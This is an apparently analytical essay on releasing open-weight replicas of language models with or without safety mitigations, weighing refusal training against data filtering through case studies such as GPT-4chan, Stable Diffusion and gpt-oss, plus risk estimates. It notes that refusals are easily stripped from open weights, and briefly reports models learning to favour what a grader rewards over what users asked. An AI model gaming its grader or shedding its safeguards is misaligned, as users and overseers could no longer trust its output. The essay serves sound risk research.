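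Small replicas are a better substitute when the researcher wants to know how something works. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, to look for the weights involved in repeating a memorised paragraph. A model this small still memorises a lot of text, but it is much easier to examine weight by weight than a large one and is too weak to do much harm.

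But a small replica lacks properties that only larger models have. Carlini and colleagues found passages that GPT-J had memorised but none of the smaller GPT-Neo models had. A small replica also cannot replace a larger model in research on advanced hacking.

### Whether findings carry over to the original

Research on a replica is useful only if it reveals something about other models, preferably including the original. Carlini and colleagues' work on GPT-Neo and OPT offers a good test because both models imitate GPT-3. If two replicas of the same model give very different results, at least one of them doesn't reliably show how the original behaves.

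Larger OPT models memorised more than smaller ones, just as larger GPT-Neo models did. The same was true of T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in text.

The amounts were completely different. In the GPT-Neo models, the percentage of passages that a model with *N* billion parameters memorised was roughly

40 + 19 log₁₀(*N* / 1.3)

By this formula, a 66-billion-parameter model would memorise about 72% of the passages and a 125-million-parameter model about 21%. OPT-66B memorised fewer passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model, although it is more than 500 times larger.

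OPT may have memorised much less than GPT-Neo because Meta had removed duplicates from its training data. It could also be that small changes in the data have a large effect on what a model memorises, or that some of the test passages were not in OPT's data at all. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right without OPT's training data. Someone who had studied only GPT-Neo would have greatly overestimated memorisation in OPT, and outsiders cannot say which of the two is closer to GPT-3.

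Leaving out mitigations does not always make a replica a better guide to its original. If the original's developer removed duplicates from the training data, a replica trained with duplicates will memorise more than the original does.

Some evidence from a closed model suggests that the pattern carries over. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, rarely copied code from its training data in normal use, and did so mostly when the prompt contained a long excerpt. That fits the finding that GPT-J repeats more text after longer prompts. Methods can carry over too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used ROME to edit facts in Mamba, a language model with a very different internal design from GPT's.

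A general pattern that appears in several model families trained on different data is therefore more likely to apply to the original. A single figure from one replica, such as GPT-Neo's 40%, is a poor estimate for any other model. The same caution applies to Tice and colleagues' figures, which come from one model size and one run per training set.

Replicas of GPT-3 are even less informative about the leading models of 2026, because much of a new model's behaviour comes from training after pretraining. According to Apollo, its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. Researchers could not have discovered this by studying GPT-J or OPT-175B, which are base models and have had no such training.

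Replicas can still suggest what to look for in the original. Tice and colleagues published their models and test questions, so a developer could ask snapshots of its own model from different points in training the same questions. Charnock and colleagues include such snapshots in their black-box level of access, so outside evaluators could also run the test without seeing the weights.

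## How much harm the missing mitigations add

Builders who release a faithful version for researchers also release it to everyone else. To find out how much harm the missing mitigations add, they have to compare releasing the faithful version with releasing the mitigated one. Most arguments about open models instead compare releasing a model with not releasing it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add compared with a baseline such as closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk without open models, and checks how well existing defences cope. The assessor then estimates how much risk the open weights add,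 considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

For a replica, the expected harm splits into two parts:

faithful release − no release = (faithful release − mitigated release) + (mitigated release − no release)

Only the first bracket is harm from the missing mitigations. EleutherAI's argument that others would have the model anyway is about the left-hand side, the total harm the faithful release would cause. If that total is close to zero, the missing mitigations add little, because a mitigation cannot prevent more harm than the release would cause. But a large total does not show that the missing mitigations are to blame, since the mitigated version might do nearly as much harm.

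Nobody has measured these quantities well. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was insufficient to show how much risk open models add beyond that of older technology. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

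### Refusals that people can remove

Anyone with a model's weights can often remove its refusal training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Some people conclude that leaving this training out of a replication does hardly any harm.

For determined attackers, that is mostly right. They may not even have to disable a model's safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open text models altered in this way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one altered copy can reach a great many users.

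The conclusion is wrong for careless deployers. A company that puts a model into a customer-service chat without testing it will keep whatever refusals the model came with, because removing them takes effort and brings the company nothing. If the model came without refusals, a careless company won't add them. But Tse and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that trains a mitigated replica on its own documents may lose some of the protection without noticing.

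Refusals can also benefit ordinary users. Someone who asks a chatbot in anger how to frighten a former partner may give up after a refusal, and is unlikely to look for an altered model. Removing refusal training also takes some skill and suitable hardware. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting such models takes so much computing power. Refusal training therefore probably keeps more people from misusing a very large replica than a small one that runs on a laptop.

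The harm from missing mitigations also depends on the original model. A faithful replica of GPT-3 is a base model, so a company that wants a chatbot has to train it to follow instructions first and can train it to refuse harmful requests at the same time. A replica of DeepSeek-R1 without the final round of safety training already follows instructions, so a careless company could put it straight into a product.

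People who want a capable model that doesn't refuse can already find one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. A weaker replica without refusals would add little to what such people can already do.

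### Why a missing filter matters more

Data filtering is harder to undo than refusal training. In the Deep Ignorance models, further training restored only part of the missing biology knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that safeguards added after the main training, including those designed to resist tampering, have held up much less well against other researchers' attacks than in their designers' own tests. So if the filter is good, the mitigated version stays different from the faithful one even after an attacker modifies it.

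A missing training-data filter is also harder to make up for than missing refusals. Anyone can add refusals to a published replica, but later users have no reliable way to remove knowledge of how to handle dangerous pathogens once the replica has learned it.

Casper and colleagues conclude that removing text about a whole field of science or engineering from the training data can give lasting protection, but removing toxic text or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not. Filtering out very narrow scientific topics has also worked poorly, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. It is still uncertain whether a filter can remove skill at attacking software without also removing the skills needed to defend it.

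| What the builders leave out | Added harm from determined attackers | Added harm from careless deployers and ordinary users | Can others add it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Small | Larger | Yes, cheaply |
| A filter for toxic text | Small | Larger | Partly, through later training |
| A filter for a field such as virology | Larger | Small | Not reliably |

The entries are judgments based on this evidence, not measurements. They suggest that a builder with a limited budget should think hardest about the virology filter, even though most users would notice refusals more.

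### O'Brien's second thoughts about filtering

Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, argued in 2026 that filtering alone cannot make open models safe. The paper had reported that attackers can train a filtered model on the missing material or put it in the prompt, but O'Brien now thinks the paper made filtering look too good and should have concentrated on breaking the filter.

O'Brien changed his mind about how useful models are to people who already have the information. The 2025 paper argued that a model would add little for an attacker who could connect it to a search tool, because the attacker could also use the tool directly. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who can program, was getting a lot of help from Claude agents that ran his experiments around the clock. If a model can help an expert that much, a filtered model that reads the right papers might also help an attacker. O'Brien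 wants developers to find ways to stop open models from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He thinks this will take new science because more of the existing methods won't be enough.

His experience with programming is only indirect evidence about biology. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models make worse use of documents about a subject they don't know than models that know it. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so the same may be true of models. If so, a filter would still hinder an attacker with web search, though less than an attacker without it.

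That question is part of one of the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list, in five groups.

| Group | Number of problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | 3 | Can dangerous abilities emerge from harmless text that a filter let through? |
| Making safeguards resist tampering | 3 | How can developers stop a model from using harmful information it looks up? |
| Testing altered models | 4 | Which alterations should testers try when they estimate the worst case? |
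| Releasing in stages | 3 | If a developer keeps part of a model on its own servers, can attackers reconstruct that part? |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | How can developers mark weights so that the mark survives further training? |

Casper and colleagues also read the documentation of ten popular open model families from 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after being deliberately trained for harm. No developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies. Some may have done more than they wrote down. Still, a group that wants to mitigate a replica has few proven methods to choose from, and its mitigated version may be only slightly safer than the faithful one.

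### GPT-4chan

In a notorious 2022 misuse of EleutherAI's replica GPT-J, Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, trained the model further on 3.3 million threads from a 4chan message board known for racist and antisemitic posts. He called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the same board without telling users that a machine was writing. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine copies of the bot wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Over a few days the total passed 30,000.

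Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face. In KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* on the model's page, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But the company kept the model up at first because researchers might learn from it. It relied on the warnings in the model card and in Kilcher's video, and switched off the tool for trying the model on the site.

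Critics objected that anyone could still download the weights and automate harassment. Hugging Face quickly released a feature for gating models, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon blocked downloads altogether. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the company later made the block permanent because it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere, The Gradient (2022) reported.

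Kilcher defended himself on grounds of marginal risk, asking his critics to name one harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words did not. The Gradient replied that he had done much of the work for anyone who wanted a hateful bot, which would particularly help people who could program but knew little about AI. That is a reasonable answer, although no one had documented the likely harm it describes.

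Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who had started the thread, told Vice that Kilcher had to use GPT-J because GPT-3's guardrails would have prevented such a bot. But those guardrails were part of OpenAI's service, not GPT-3's weights. Adding mitigations to GPT-J's weights would probably not have stopped Kilcher. He could have removed any refusals, and if EleutherAI had filtered toxic text out of the training data, his fine-tuning on 4chan threads would have reintroduced it. The episode is good evidence that people misuse open weights, but weak evidence that the missing mitigations made the misuse possible.

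### What happened with image generators

The evidence of harm is stronger for image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two released in 2022. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service, removed sexual images from the training data, and checked both prompts and generated images. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on the weakly filtered LAION-5B dataset and published the model's weights with a safety filter that users could easily switch off.

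Altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 for this on a large scale. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though the reports also covered other kinds of exploitation and other tools.

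Unlike Stability AI, however, OpenAI both filtered its training data and kept its model's weights private. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the abuse Stability AI would have prevented if it had filtered Stable Diffusion's training data but still released the weights.

Kamachee and colleagues also studied ten families of open-weight video generators. One family accounted for 16% of the search results for these models in general Reddit communities and 40% in communities for sexual content. For another family, the figures were 4% and 0.2%. Better filtering may not explain the difference, because the families also differ in quality and popularity. According to Casper and colleagues, the first family's developer even mentions safety filtering briefly in its technical report, whereas most of the image and video reports they checked did not mention it. Testing the effect of filtering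 would require training the same generator with and without sexual images.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that obstacles reduce harm even when people can get past them. This contradicts the view that removable safeguards are pointless, and it is plausible for abuse that many people commit with little planning. It is less relevant to terrorism, which a few determined people could commit. Biderman, who defended open release before the Senate, co-wrote the paper. It states that developers "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced when they train video generators without effective filtering and publish the weights without sufficient safeguards.

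The harm from Stable Diffusion also grew after its release. At first, people mostly used it to make images of celebrities. Within months, others had published tools that could make images of a person from only a few photographs, which put anyone with a social media account at risk. An assessment on the day of release would have missed much of this harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even the version modified to be as capable as possible in these fields was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the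 frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study compares releasing the model with withholding it, assuming that attackers will get past the safeguards. A group with a replica could make the same comparison for its faithful version. If releasing that version would, even in the worst case, add almost nothing to the harm people can already do with what is public, then the missing mitigations add almost nothing to deliberate misuse. The group can learn this without training a mitigated version.

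Relying on such a result has two problems. First, o3 may not have been a safe baseline. In mid-2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, properly tested, was already above the level at which companies' own policies call for special protection against weapons misuse. Second, if every developer compares its model only with the last open release, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total keeps growing.

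### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt discussed o3 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), an essay about models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that it had this ability.

Greenblatt estimated that open models of this kind would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He was comparing them with a world in which no such model had open weights and closed models had good safeguards. Most of the deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points:

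0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

The rest of the 100,000 must come from a higher probability or from deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt stressed that the estimate was very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people would attempt such an attack. One reader thought 0.1% was too low, and another pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive attacks available to them.

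Greenblatt guessed that filtering out virology data, or removing the knowledge after training, might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. By his figures, leaving out these measures would add 50,000 to 67,000 expected deaths a year.

He still thought that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Outside safety researchers could train them freely, use them without refusals and study their internals, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. He believed these benefits would slightly reduce a much larger danger from AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open models would only have to reduce that number by one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths.

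This conclusion depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. If a takeover is a thousand times less likely, open models would have to reduce that risk by a sixteenth to offset each year of deaths, which is hard to believe. Greenblatt himself called the benefit "pretty uncertain" and declined to campaign for such releases. He also said the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

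A reader doubted that researchers would use large open models much, having found little sign of safety research on the full DeepSeek-R1 but more on small models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit might be negligible, though he expected researchers to move to larger models. Casper and colleagues are more positive and cite R1 as a release that made independent safety research possible.

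None of the research Greenblatt had in mind requires a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. He wrote that companies releasing open models at this level should at least filter out virology data. His argument therefore supports open weights, but not a faithful replica of a model trained on virology data.

His answer changes for more capable models.

| What the model can do | Greenblatt's view of releasing the weights |
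|---|---|
| Significantly help amateurs make biological weapons | Probably more good than harm, if the developer takes precautions |
| Significantly speed up research on biological weapons | Probably harmful, but less certain than for AI research |
| Speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast | Probably harmful |
| Copy itself and keep running without human help | Probably harmful |

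### How long the added harm lasts

Greenblatt's estimate assumed that no model at the first of these levels had open weights, which is probably no longer true. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and Opus 4.7 is a much later model than Opus 4. A new replica as strong as Opus 4 would therefore add far fewer than 100,000 expected deaths a year.

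Estimates of how quickly open models catch up with closed ones depend on the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the delay from the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How far behind are open models?* (2026) give longer delays for some kinds of test.

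| Who measured it | Kind of test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

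The longer delay on private tests suggests that public test scores overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because some of the public questions end up in the models' training data. Raschka also notes that companies may have had equally good models privately before releasing them.

Copying a model usually takes longer than this. Meta released OPT-175B almost two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. If a group took a year to copy a leading model today and open models stayed three months behind, better open models would have been available for nine months by the time the group finished. But these tests measure general ability or hacking, and a model can score well on them without knowledge of one particular dangerous subject. If other developers begin to filter virology out of their training data, a replica that keeps it could become the most useful open model for an attacker, even though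 it is weaker at everything else.

The harm that a missing mitigation adds is therefore roughly

*h* × *e* × *T*

where *h* is the yearly harm from the faithful version while nothing comparable is public, *e* is the share of that harm the mitigation would prevent, and *T* is the number of years until someone else publishes an equally dangerous model without it. With Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year, a filter that halves the risk and a wait of three months, the result is 12,500 expected deaths. If a comparable unfiltered model is already public, it is zero. If every other developer held back for four years, it would be 200,000. The more careful other developers are, the more harm a single careless release does.

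Builders have to guess *T* in advance, and they cannot take the weights back if they guess wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn its open gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Blocking GPT-4chan did not remove the existing copies, and Meta could not recall LLaMA after the leak.

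A group that is unsure can publish the mitigated version first and the faithful one later, once comparable unfiltered models are public. If open models keep catching up as quickly as they did in 2026, researchers would usually wait less than a year. AISI describes the same delay as time for defenders to prepare, though some may not use it well. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, another open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

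### Where the answer changes for a replica

For a replica about as strong as GPT-3, *T* is zero. Builders still have a reason to recommend a mitigated version, because some companies are careless, but they have hardly any reason to withhold the faithful one.

If a replica could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon, filtering virology text out of its training data could prevent many deaths, and few researchers would miss that text. The builders should therefore filter the data, even if the original's developer did not, unless equally dangerous unfiltered models are already public. They can still leave out refusal training that the original lacked, because it would do little to stop a determined attacker.

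Builders will rarely know exactly when a replica reaches this level. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed models, who can still monitor users and restrict access if their tests missed something. Z.ai co-wrote that advice in November 2026 and also makes GLM-5.2, the model that refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

As replicas become even more capable, *h* continues to rise but *e* may fall. Filtering does less to limit a model that can find the missing papers, understand them and guide someone through the work, as O'Brien fears. The faithful and mitigated versions would then be about equally dangerous, and the builders would have to decide whether to release either. In hacking, the best open models may already be close to that point, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of Moonshot's test after filtering.
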